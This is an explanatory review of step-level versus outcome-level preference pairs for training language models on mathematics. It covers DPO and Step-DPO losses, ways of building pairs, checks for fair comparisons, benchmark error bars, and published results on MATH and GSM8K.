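# Step-level versus outcome-level preference pairs for mathematical reasoning: the evidence

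## How preference pairs train a model to do mathematics

Preference training improves a language model using pairs of texts, one better than the other. For mathematics, these pairs are of two kinds. An outcome-level pair contains two whole solutions to the same problem, one ending in the right answer and the other in a wrong one. A step-level pair contains a good next step and a bad one from the same point in a solution. Since mid-2024, researchers have disagreed about whether step-level pairs train better models, and much of the disagreement stems from how the training changes a model's probabilities.

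A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To generate a solution, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, often hundreds of times. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning of these models as repeated next-token prediction.

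Models do much better if they write out intermediate steps before the answer (chain of thought). In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6% on grade-school problems when trained to write out the steps, but 5.2% when trained to give only the answer. However, each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the rest, so a mistake in one step can spoil everything after it.

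### From imitation to preference

Training for mathematics usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. Write $x$ for the problem, $y$ for a worked solution, $y_t$ for its token at position $t$, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. SFT adjusts the parameters to make this quantity as large as possible over the whole collection, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, set out:

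$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token contributes a term, whether it is in a good step or a bad one.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives a model only solutions to imitate. In *Step-DPO*, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) suspect that this is why its benefits level off, because raising the probability of good solutions also raises the probability of bad ones. This is plausible in mathematics, where a correct step and an incorrect one may differ by a single digit, as in "a quarter of 32" and "a quarter of 72". Preference training adds examples of bad solutions and trains the model to make them less likely.

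The older way of doing this had two stages. Developers first fitted a reward model, a second network that scores answers, to human preferences, and then used reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss function could replace both stages. Their method goes by the initials DPO. The derivation starts from the goal that the older method already had, which was to earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ without drifting far from a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The best model for that goal has a known form:

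$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": dividing the right-hand side by a number $Z(x)$, the same for every answer to the problem, makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

so the language model itself contains an implicit reward. The last ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that answer $y_w$ beats answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Both answers belong to the same problem, so the awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ drops out of the difference. What remains is the DPO loss. With $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, it reads

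$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The ratio $\rho(y_w)$ is the probability that the model in training gives the preferred answer $y_w$, divided by the probability that the reference model gives it. Its logarithm is positive when training has made that answer more likely. The ratio $\rho(y_l)$ is defined in the same way for the rejected answer $y_l$. The margin is $\beta$ times the first logarithm minus the second. The function $\sigma$ maps the margin to a value between 0 and 1, and the negative logarithm of that value is a penalty that shrinks as the margin grows. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all pairs.

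The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the model as it was after SFT and before preference training. The loss therefore depends only on how much the model's preferences have changed since then. The larger $\beta$ is, the smaller the change needed to bring the loss down, so the model stays closer to where it started. Lai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 for their 72-billion-parameter model and 0.4 for the others.

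Suppose $\beta = 0.4$ and the starting model gives the preferred solution in a pair a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −22. Before training, both ratios equal 1, the margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. If training moves the two log-probabilities to −18 and −25, the logarithms of the ratios become 2 and −3, the margin is $0.4 \times (2 + 3) = 2$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(2) = 0.127$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same shifts would give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474, so further drift from the starting model could still reduce the loss by much more.

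Rafailov and colleagues also derived how much weight each pair gets in the parameter update. The weight is proportional to $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.119 once the margin reaches 2. Pairs that the model orders incorrectly therefore get the most weight, and pairs that it already orders correctly get less as their margin grows.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two solutions' log-probabilities, so it can fall even when the preferred solution becomes less likely. If the preferred solution's log-probability drops from −20 to −21 while the rejected one's drops from −22 to −28, the margin is again 2 and the loss again 0.127.

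### One problem, two pairs

Consider a short word problem. A baker fills 6 trays with 12 rolls each. She sells 40 rolls in the morning and a quarter of the remaining rolls in the afternoon. How many rolls are left? A model writes:

1. The baker makes 6 × 12 = 72 rolls.
2. After the morning, 72 − 40 = 32 rolls remain.
3. In the afternoon she sells a quarter of 72, which is 18.
4. That leaves 32 − 18 = 14 rolls.

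The right answer is 24. Step 3 takes a quarter of the wrong number, and step 4 does correct arithmetic on the result. Building an outcome-level pair means sampling more solutions from the model until one ends in 24. A step-level pair keeps steps 1 and 2 as a shared prefix and compares only what comes next.

| | Outcome-level pair | Step-level pair |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The problem | The problem and steps 1 and 2 |
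| Preferred | "There are 6 × 12 = 72 rolls at first. By noon 72 − 40 = 32 are left. Three quarters of those stay unsold, so 24 are left." | "In the afternoon she sells a quarter of 32, which is 8." |
| Rejected | Steps 1 to 4 as above, ending in 14 | "In the afternoon she sells a quarter of 72, which is 18." |

Step-DPO, the method that Lai and colleagues introduced in June 2024, applies DPO to pairs of the step-level kind. If the first error falls in step $k$, and $s_{1 \sim k-1}$ stands for the correct steps before it, the loss is

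$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Step-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_{\text{win}} \mid x; s_{1 \sim k-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{win}} \mid x; s_{1 \sim k-1})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_{\text{lose}} \mid x; s_{1 \sim k-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{lose}} \mid x; s_{1 \sim k-1})}\right)\right]$$

The objective has the same form as DPO's, but it conditions on the shared prefix as well as the problem, and it compares single steps instead of whole solutions. Once a person or GPT-4 has found the first wrong step, the starting model continues from the shared prefix several times to produce a replacement. The first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes $s_{\text{win}}$. Some of these steps are wrong even though the final answer is right, so Lai and colleagues allow for a further check by a person or GPT-4.

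### Do good steps take the blame?

Lai and colleagues argue for the change because most wrong solutions start correctly, with the first mistake often coming midway. Rejecting the whole solution also penalises the good steps before the mistake, which adds noise to the training. In the bakery example, the outcome-level pair penalises "The baker makes 6 × 12 = 72 rolls" as well as the faulty step 3. In their own comparison, Step-DPO outperformed DPO.

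*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) provides earlier evidence for this observation. People labelled the individual steps of model-written solutions. In the main phase, only 13.2% of the solutions reached the correct answer, yet 74.1% of the labelled steps were correct. The percentage of correct steps is probably higher than it would be for wrong solutions in general, because the labellers stopped at the first bad step, leaving later steps uncounted, and the team deliberately chose wrong solutions that looked convincing.

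DPO penalises good steps in a rejected solution only where their wording differs from the preferred solution's. The log-probability of a solution is a sum over tokens, and the loss subtracts one solution's sum from the other's. If both solutions open with exactly the same tokens, the terms for that opening are identical and cancel. (For the same reason, the Step-DPO loss on a pair equals the ordinary DPO loss on two solutions cut off after step $k$.) In the table, the wording differs, so training makes one way of saying that 6 × 12 = 72 less likely and another more likely, for no mathematical reason.

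With enough outcome-level pairs, much of the penalty on correct steps in rejected solutions may cancel out. A correct first step appears in both preferred and rejected solutions, so training raises its probability in some pairs and lowers it in others, and the changes roughly offset each other. The mistaken step "a quarter of 72" appears almost only in rejected solutions, so the reductions in its probability accumulate. On this view, a model trained on a large set of outcome-level pairs learns which steps are wrong without anyone marking them.

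The labels for such a set also cost very little, since a program can compare the final number with an answer key. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues saw no simple way to automate step labels and paid people for about 800,000 of them. Final-answer labels are also fairly reliable, though some solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning and are labeled correct.

There is some evidence that final-answer labels can teach a model about steps. Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers, which are models that score solutions, only on whether the final answer was right. One version made a single prediction for the finished solution, and another made one after every token. The per-token version learned more slowly but ended up better. They guessed that it had learned to judge the reasoning throughout, while the other had only memorised answers. Verifiers do not write solutions, so this result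 is only suggestive for preference training.

By contrast, Lightman and colleagues argue that most solutions to a hard problem go wrong somewhere, so labeling one more solution "wrong" gives little information about where the error is. They found that step labels produced clearly better reward models than outcome labels on competition problems. Uesato and colleagues (2022) had found the two kinds of feedback about equally effective on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference to scale, arguing that a small amount of step feedback does about as well as a large amount of outcome feedback, and that step feedback does better as its quantity grows. Both results concern feedback used to train reward models. If preference pairs behave similarly, the practical question is how many outcome-level pairs it takes to match one step-level pair.

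### Rollouts and process reward models

Much later work gets its step labels from rollouts instead of people. A rollout is a continuation sampled from a partial solution to see how often it reaches the right answer. Suppose that 7 of 8 rollouts from the end of step 2 in the bakery solution reach 24, but only 1 of 8 from the end of the faulty step 3. The drop suggests that the error is in step 3. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) lists four systems that build their step labels by this kind of sampling, called Monte Carlo estimation. The only outside information this method needs is the answer key, so many "step-level" labels are derived from final-answer labels.

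A process reward model scores each step of a solution. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines this score as $p_t = \text{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}], x_t)$, the probability that step $x_t$ is correct given the question $q$ and the earlier steps. An outcome reward model returns one probability, $p = \text{ORM}(q, x)$, for the whole solution $x$. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities to get one score per solution.

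### The tests

Four tests recur in the experiments. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues built, has about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take between 2 and 8 steps of basic arithmetic, with 1,319 for testing. MATH, from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021), has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, with 5,000 for testing. MATH-500 is the random subset of those 5,000 that Lightman and colleagues kept for testing when they moved the other 4,500 into their training data. The AIME is an American invitational examination of 15 questions, each with a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. Two versions appear every year, so each question accounts for 3.3 percentage points of a score on the year's 30 questions. All four tests are usually scored on the final answer alone.

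When Step-DPO appeared, leading models could still improve on these tests. Lai and colleagues list GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, at 95.8% on GSM8K, 76.6% on MATH and 2 out of 30 on the 2024 AIME. The best models now solve nearly every problem. Wikiel (2026) records 99.0% on GSM8K for o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the leaderboard in Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro led in January 2026 with 96.4%, and in Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led in April with 98.13% on the 2024 and 2025 exams. Vals AI has since stopped running both tests on new models. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which puts GPT-5.5 at 97% on the AIME, calls such tests no longer useful for telling the best models apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a far harder set of problems.

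The old tests are still somewhat useful for comparing training methods on smaller models. The models that Lai and colleagues started from scored between about 52% and 69% on MATH, which leaves plenty of room for a better method to score higher.

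## What a fair comparison must hold equal

A higher score on one of these tests is evidence for step-level pairs only if the step-level and outcome-level runs were alike in everything else that affects the result. This is hard to arrange, partly because researchers use "step-level" for at least four different designs.

### Four designs with one name

Step-DPO, the method of Lai and colleagues, compares one step with one step after a shared prefix.

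Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, work in the opposite direction, starting with a solution that reaches the right answer. They cut it at a random step and have the model continue from there until it produces a wrong answer. To get more mistakes, they gradually raise the sampling temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable) from 1.1 to at most 1.4. Each pair contrasts two whole endings to the same beginning, and nobody marks the faulty step. In the bakery problem, both texts would open with 72 rolls baked and 32 left. The preferred one would go on to 24 and the rejected one to 14. Lu and colleagues mix these pairs with ordinary outcome-level pairs in one training run.

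In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) keep the preferred solution whole and cut only the rejected one. They use rollouts to find the step of a wrong solution after which success is least likely, and discard everything after it. The rejected bakery text would stop at "a quarter of 72, which is 18", while the preferred text would continue to 24. The two texts don't have to share any opening words, so the loss can still penalise a correct first step in the rejected one.

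Setlur and colleagues also prove a theorem about step-level pairs that share a prefix and differ in the next step. If the better step in each pair tends to raise the chance of success more, DPO on those pairs has the same optimum as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by how much it raises that chance. Most of their experiments use pairs that only approximate this setup, so the theorem supports the experiments indirectly.

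In *Beyond Step Pruning*, Zhao, Min and colleagues introduce a method called ISLA. At each point in a reference solution, they ask the model for the next step, then treat the reference's step as preferred and the model's as rejected. They describe no check that the model's step is wrong. If the reference has "a quarter of 32, which is 8" and the model writes "32 ÷ 4 = 8 rolls go in the afternoon", the pair trains the model to prefer one correct sentence to another. Two filters probably make such pairs rarer. The researchers keep only problems that their model failed in all eight attempts, and from those only the reference steps that score highest for being both improbable to the model and helpful in reaching the right answer.

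| Design | Preferred text | Rejected text | Shared prefix | Why the rejected text counts as worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-level DPO | Whole solution | Whole solution | Only by chance | Its final answer is wrong |
| Step-DPO | One step | One step | Yes | GPT-4 or a person found an error in it |
| Step-Controlled DPO | Rest of the solution | Rest of the solution | Yes | Its final answer is wrong |
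| Setlur and colleagues | Whole solution | Solution up to the fatal step | Only by chance | Continuations from it rarely succeed |
| ISLA | One step | One step | Yes | The model wrote it, not the reference |

### Why a shared prefix cancels

Three of these designs apply the loss only to the text after the shared prefix, which makes no difference for DPO.

Write $p$ for the prefix, $a$ for the preferred ending and $b$ for the rejected one. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its prefix times the probability of the ending given that prefix, so the logarithms add. With $\rho$ again standing for the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's,

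$$\log \rho(p,a) = \log \rho(p) + \log \rho(a \mid p), \qquad \log \rho(p,b) = \log \rho(p) + \log \rho(b \mid p)$$

The DPO margin is $\beta$ times the difference between the two:

$$\beta\big[\log\rho(p)+\log\rho(a \mid p)\big]-\beta\big[\log\rho(p)+\log\rho(b \mid p)\big] = \beta\log\rho(a \mid p)-\beta\log\rho(b \mid p)$$

The prefix term disappears whatever the model's parameters are, so it adds nothing to the gradient either. (Training can still change the prefix's probability indirectly, because all text depends on the same parameters.)

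Suppose two three-step solutions share their opening step, and training has produced these log-ratios:

| | Step 1 (shared) | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Rejected | 1.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.2 |

With $\beta = 1$, the margin over the whole solutions is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. Leaving out step 1 gives 1.0 − (−0.8), which is also 1.8. Comparing only step 2 gives 0.4 − (−0.5) = 0.9.

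So removing the prefix does not change the margin, but removing the later steps halves it. The smaller margin gives the pair more weight in the next update, because $\sigma(-0.9)$ is 0.29 and $\sigma(-1.8)$ is 0.14. Truncation also changes which text the model learns from. In the bakery problem, a whole rejected ending includes "32 − 18 = 14", which is correct arithmetic on a wrong number, and the loss penalises it. A single-step pair avoids this penalty but does not train the model to finish the solution.

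A shared prefix cancels only if the loss sums log-probabilities without dividing by length. Some methods related to DPO divide by length, which gives the prefix more weight in the shorter text than in the longer one, so it no longer cancels.

Zhao and colleagues write that shared prefixes "can confuse the DPO loss". Identical prefixes can't, because their terms cancel in the loss. But the worry is reasonable for the sampled solutions they show, whose openings express the same idea in different words ("We can use the binomial theorem", "We will first consider the binomial expansion") and so don't cancel.

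Since the mask over the prefix has no effect, Step-Controlled DPO amounts to ordinary DPO on specially chosen pairs of whole solutions. If it beats outcome-level DPO, the improvement comes from the choice of pairs.

Sharing a prefix, truncating solutions and changing the source of the labels are therefore separate changes, and most papers make more than one of them. Step-DPO and ISLA make all three. Step-Controlled DPO keeps whole endings and final-answer labels, but it raises the temperature as well as sharing a prefix. Setlur and colleagues use the same preferred solutions for their outcome-level baseline, so their comparison mainly tests the effect of where the rejected text stops, though they need rollouts to find that point.

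Who writes the preferred text can matter too. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, Step-DPO raised accuracy on MATH from 54.8% to 55.8% when the model wrote its own corrected steps, and to 55.1% when GPT-4 wrote them.

An experimenter could separate these effects by training a series of models. The first would train on ordinary outcome-level pairs, the second on pairs with a shared prefix, the third on shared-prefix pairs with both endings cut after one step, and the fourth on the same kind of one-step pairs, with GPT-4 labeling the steps.

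### A checklist

Apart from the design of the pairs, nine things should be equal, or at least known, before a difference in scores is good evidence about step-level training.

- Starting model. The three 7-billion-parameter models that Lu and colleagues started from scored 28.2%, 39.3% and 43.2% on MATH before preference training. A gain over one of them is not comparable with a gain over another.
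- Problems. Zhao and colleagues resampled the questions in Step-DPO's training data and found that a model already solved 75.6% of them at least half the time. Their own set contains only problems that the model kept failing. A method trained on one set and a rival trained on the other would differ in difficulty as well as in kind of pair.
- Number of pairs. Lu and colleagues built a second, "data-equal" DPO baseline with about 30,000 outcome-level pairs, to match the 30,000 or so in their mixture.
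- Trained tokens. Only tokens after a shared prefix count, so a step-level pair usually trains on far less text than an outcome-level pair. Zhao and colleagues report this for the preferred side: their selected steps contain 12% of the tokens in the DPO data for two of their models and 20% for the smallest.
- Optimiser steps, meaning updates to the parameters. Lu and colleagues trained for two passes over the data in batches of 64. Their smaller DPO baseline, with about 12,000 pairs, therefore got roughly 375 updates, while the full mixture got about 940.
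- Tuning effort. Using one value of $\beta$ for both methods looks fair, but truncation shrinks the margin, so the best value may differ. Each method should get the same number of trial settings, scored on problems outside the test.
- Sampling budget. Rollouts use computation that could have gone into sampling more outcome-level pairs.
- Labeller. If GPT-4 finds the errors, the step-level run learns from a stronger model, while the outcome-level run learns only from an answer key.
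- Choice of checkpoint, meaning which saved copy of the model gets the final test. *PreSO* (2026), which compares two ways of training a model on its own outputs, reports each method's highest score across checkpoints. The rival method, OPSD, peaked early and then declined in every repeated run on the larger model, so a comparison of final checkpoints would have looked worse for it. Taking the highest test score also rewards luck, especially for a method with more checkpoints to choose from. A separate validation set avoids both problems.

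No experiment can hold everything on the list equal at once. With equal numbers of pairs, the step-level run usually trains on fewer tokens, and equalizing the tokens means giving it many more pairs. It then matters which method the imbalance favours. A step-level method that wins with equal pairs and fewer trained tokens has won despite a disadvantage, at least in the amount of text. If it also had GPT-4 as its labeller, the win is much harder to interpret.

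Final-answer labels are sometimes almost as good as careful ones. Lu and colleagues checked 369 steps in 87 solutions that had reached the right answer and found errors in two.

### How much of a gap is noise

Even a perfectly matched experiment tests each model on a limited set of problems, and a different set of equal difficulty would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test problems as a random draw from a much larger pool. If a model gets a share $s$ of $n$ problems right, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the random deviation, is

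$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

A score near 55% on MATH's 5,000 test problems has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45 / 5000} = 0.0070$, or 0.7 percentage points. When two scores are independent, their squared standard errors add, so the standard error of the difference is $0.7 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 1.0 point. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, which means it must exceed 1.96 standard errors.

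| Test | Problems | Assumed score | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 55% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 88% | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 55% | 2.2 | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 55% | 9.1 | 12.8 | 25 |

These errors are large relative to the effects being measured. Step-DPO raised MATH scores by 1.0 to 3.0 points over the starting models, and its lead over outcome-level DPO was smaller. The same problem affects model comparisons in general. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for this kind of analysis, reports that a third of the gaps between adjacent models on one public ranking were not statistically significant.

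The formula probably understates the uncertainty because it leaves out factors such as prompt wording. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

### Paired tests

Treating the two scores as independent wastes information when both models answer the same problems. Hard problems tend to be hard for both, so if the test happens to contain many of them, both scores fall together and the difference hardly moves. Miller gives the standard error that takes this into account, where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' results across problems:

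$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2r\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

If each model's accuracy on MATH has a standard error of 0.7 points, the standard error of the difference between two models is 1.0 points when their results on individual problems are uncorrelated, 0.7 when the correlation is 0.5, and about 0.45 when it is 0.8. Two models trained from the same starting model should agree on many problems, so a correlation of 0.8 may be realistic for comparisons of preference pairs.

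However, readers can't work out the correlation from the published scores. Suppose model A solves 2,800 of the 5,000 problems (56%) and model B solves 2,750 (55%). If they disagree on only 500 problems, with A alone solving 275 and B alone solving 225, the standard error of the difference is close to $\sqrt{500}/5000$, or 0.45 points, and the 1.0-point lead is significant. If they disagree on 1,500 problems, split 775 to 725, the standard error is 0.77 points, and the same lead could easily be luck. Readers can tell these cases apart only from a list of which problems each model solved, so papers that compare training methods should publish one.

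If that list is missing, the ordinary standard error of one score can serve as a rough substitute for the paired standard error of the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two are about the same on most tests. By that rule, a lead needs to be about 1.4 points on MATH or 4.4 points on MATH-500 to be significant. The rule comes from models in general, and the true threshold may well be lower for two closely related models.

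Wang also splits the noise into data noise, which comes from the choice of test problems, and prediction noise. Prediction noise arises because a model that samples its answers may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. For differences between models on MATH-500, the data noise was typically less than half the prediction noise. Averaging several answers to each problem would therefore make small tests considerably more informative.

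Many papers avoid prediction noise by using greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token. This makes a test repeatable but not necessarily more precise. Miller describes a true/false test on which a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Sampling one answer per question gives a variance of 1/4, and averaging over many answers per question could remove two thirds of it. With greedy decoding, the model always gets a given question right or always gets it wrong, so the variance is still 1/4 but averaging can no longer reduce it.

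Error bars in papers often cover only one of these sources of noise. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports DPO scores over five sampling seeds, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points on MATH and 0.7 to 1.8 on MATH-500. These measure how much one trained model's score varies when it answers the same problems again. They don't cover the choice of problems, so they are too small for judging whether one method is better than another. On very small tests, sampling noise alone is large. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), one small model scored 84.9% on MATH-500 with a spread of 0.3 points, and 28.7% on the 2024 AIME with a spread of 4.8.

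### The same recipe, run twice

A paired test can show that one trained model is better than another, but not that the method behind it is better, because training the same model again on the same pairs gives a somewhat different result. The seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of any parameters that training adds to the model. Early differences from either source can grow over hundreds of updates.

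*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with new seeds, keeping the data, settings and test the same and using greedy decoding. The variation between runs was roughly twice the ±3.4-point sampling error of its 1,000-question test.

The results of preference training can also vary a good deal between seeds, though not always. *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of physical reasoning, includes repeated runs of two relatives of DPO (KTO and SimPO) with the same starting model, preference data and test questions. KTO scored 47.8% with one seed and 50.3% with another. SimPO scored 57.2% both times, although its scores on individual groups of questions changed by up to two points.

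A paired test doesn't reliably account for variation between training seeds. When Wang compared runs that differed only in their seed, the test found more statistically significant differences than expected by chance on one benchmark and fewer on another.

A fair comparison requires training each method several times, preferably with matching seeds. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) does this for two reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO and VEPO, on six mathematics tests. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, VEPO led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points for the three seeds, and with a 7-billion-parameter model it led by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9. Three runs are few, but a lead this steady is unlikely to come from a lucky seed.

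## Results when both sides get the same number of pairs

Matching the number of pairs is one of the easier items on the checklist, and several teams have done it, including Lai and colleagues for Step-DPO and Lu and colleagues for Step-Controlled DPO. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) came close to matching the number in *Self-Explore*, two months before Step-DPO appeared.

Other comparisons are less closely matched. Zhao and colleagues gave both of their runs the same problems and the same preferred text, but not the same number of pairs. Lin (2025), in *MDPO*, and Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, compared their own methods with DPO and Step-DPO, but it is unclear how many pairs were used to train each of those two baselines.

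The table gives accuracy in percent for each starting model and for the two models trained from it. "Six tests" is a plain average over GSM8K, MATH-500 and four others. DeepMath is a collection of harder problems.

| Study | Starting model | Test | Pairs per side | Before | Outcome-level | Step-level | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | MATH | 5,000 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 0.8 |
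| Lai and colleagues | Qwen2-72B | MATH | 5,000 | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 | 1.6 |
| Lu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | MATH | About 30,000 | 43.2 | 45.7 | 47.7 | 2.0 |
| Lu and colleagues | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MATH | About 30,000 | 28.2 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 0.3 |
| Lu and colleagues | MathCoder-Mistral-7B | MATH | About 31,000 | 39.3 | 41.1 | 43.3 | 2.2 |
| Lu and colleagues | InternLM2-20B | MATH | About equal | 55.8 | 57.5 | 58.1 | 0.6 |
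| Hwang and colleagues | DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH | Nearly equal | 34.8 | 34.9 | 37.7 | 2.8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Six tests | More step-level | 3.2 | 33.0 | 38.4 | 5.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Six tests | More step-level | 40.3 | 44.5 | 45.5 | 1.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Six tests | More step-level | 48.6 | 52.5 | 53.7 | 1.2 |
| Lin | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | MATH | Unclear | 54.2 | 54.6 | 55.1 | 0.5 |
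| Mohsin and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) | DeepMath | Unclear | 64.2 | 65.3 | 66.8 | 1.5 |
| Mohsin and colleagues | Qwen3 (8B) | DeepMath | Unclear | 61.5 | 62.7 | 63.9 | 1.2 |
| Mohsin and colleagues | Gemma-2 (9B) | DeepMath | Unclear | 26.1 | 27.8 | 28.4 | 0.6 |

The step-level run scored higher in every row, but by less than two points in ten of the fourteen.

### Step-DPO on 5,000 pairs

Lai and colleagues trained each of two models once with DPO and once with Step-DPO. They used 5,000 training examples, half of their full dataset, and tested on MATH. DPO raised the smaller model's accuracy by 0.2 percentage points and the larger model's by 0.8, while Step-DPO raised them by 1.0 and 2.4. Of the 5,000 test problems, Step-DPO solved about 40 more than DPO with the smaller model and about 80 more with the larger one.

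Neither lead is statistically significant if the scores are treated as independent, since scores in this range would need to differ by about 2 points on 5,000 problems. A paired test might find the lead on the larger model significant, but it would require the results on individual problems. Each method has only one score per model, so the effect of the training seed is unknown.

DPO has the advantage of more text in this experiment, but some of Step-DPO's lead may come from GPT-4's knowledge of mathematics, passed on through the labels.

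It is harder to judge whether DPO was tested fairly. The main text describes in detail how the team built the step-level pairs but not the outcome-level ones, and it gives training settings only for Step-DPO. If DPO used the same settings (8 passes over the data in batches of 128 for the smaller model), either method would get about 310 updates from 5,000 pairs. But a learning rate and $\beta$ that work well for single steps may be wrong for whole solutions.

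The team also measured how well the trained models could tell preferred text from rejected text in 3,000 held-out examples. The DPO models did poorly, and their margin between preferred and rejected text soon stopped growing. However, the examples apparently came from the step-level dataset, which would give models trained on step-level pairs an advantage, so the MATH scores are better evidence.

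### Step-Controlled DPO and its two baselines

Lu and colleagues used only final answers as labels, which removes the doubt about GPT-4. To make outcome-level pairs, they had the starting model answer each GSM8K and MATH training question until it had produced one right and one wrong solution or reached 100 attempts. They dropped right solutions containing words such as "error" or "apologies", which suggest that the model made a mistake and corrected it. For their main model, this gave about 6,500 pairs from each dataset.

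The shared-prefix pairs reuse the preferred solutions from this set and add wrong endings. The team sampled these endings at a gradually rising temperature because a constantly high one produced garbled strings, which contain no mathematical mistake to learn from.

Each model then went through three training runs. The small DPO run used only the original outcome-level pairs, about 12,000 of them. The "data-equal" DPO run added more outcome-level pairs, in the same proportions of GSM8K and MATH problems as the Step-Controlled DPO mixture. The Step-Controlled DPO run added shared-prefix pairs instead. All three runs included the original pairs, so the experiment measures what the additional pairs contributed. These numbered 17,000 to 19,000 for the 7-billion-parameter models.

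| Starting model | GSM8K, adding outcome-level pairs | GSM8K, adding shared-prefix pairs | MATH, adding outcome-level pairs | MATH, adding shared-prefix pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.2 | +1.3 | +0.6 | +2.6 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | +0.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | −0.9 | +1.2 | −1.8 | +0.4 |
| InternLM2-20B | +1.2 | +1.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 |

Shared-prefix pairs helped more than outcome-level pairs in all eight cases. The Mistral-7B result is the most convincing because adding outcome-level pairs still improved that model a little, but shared-prefix pairs improved its MATH score by 2.0 points more.

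With MathCoder, Step-Controlled DPO also beat the data-equal run on MATH, scoring 43.3% against 41.1%. Most of that 2.2-point lead exists because the data-equal run did worse than the small run, which scored 42.9%. Step-Controlled DPO beat the small run by only 0.4 points, or about 20 problems. The data-equal run also did worse than the small run on GSM8K, where Step-Controlled DPO led them by 2.1 and 1.2 points respectively.

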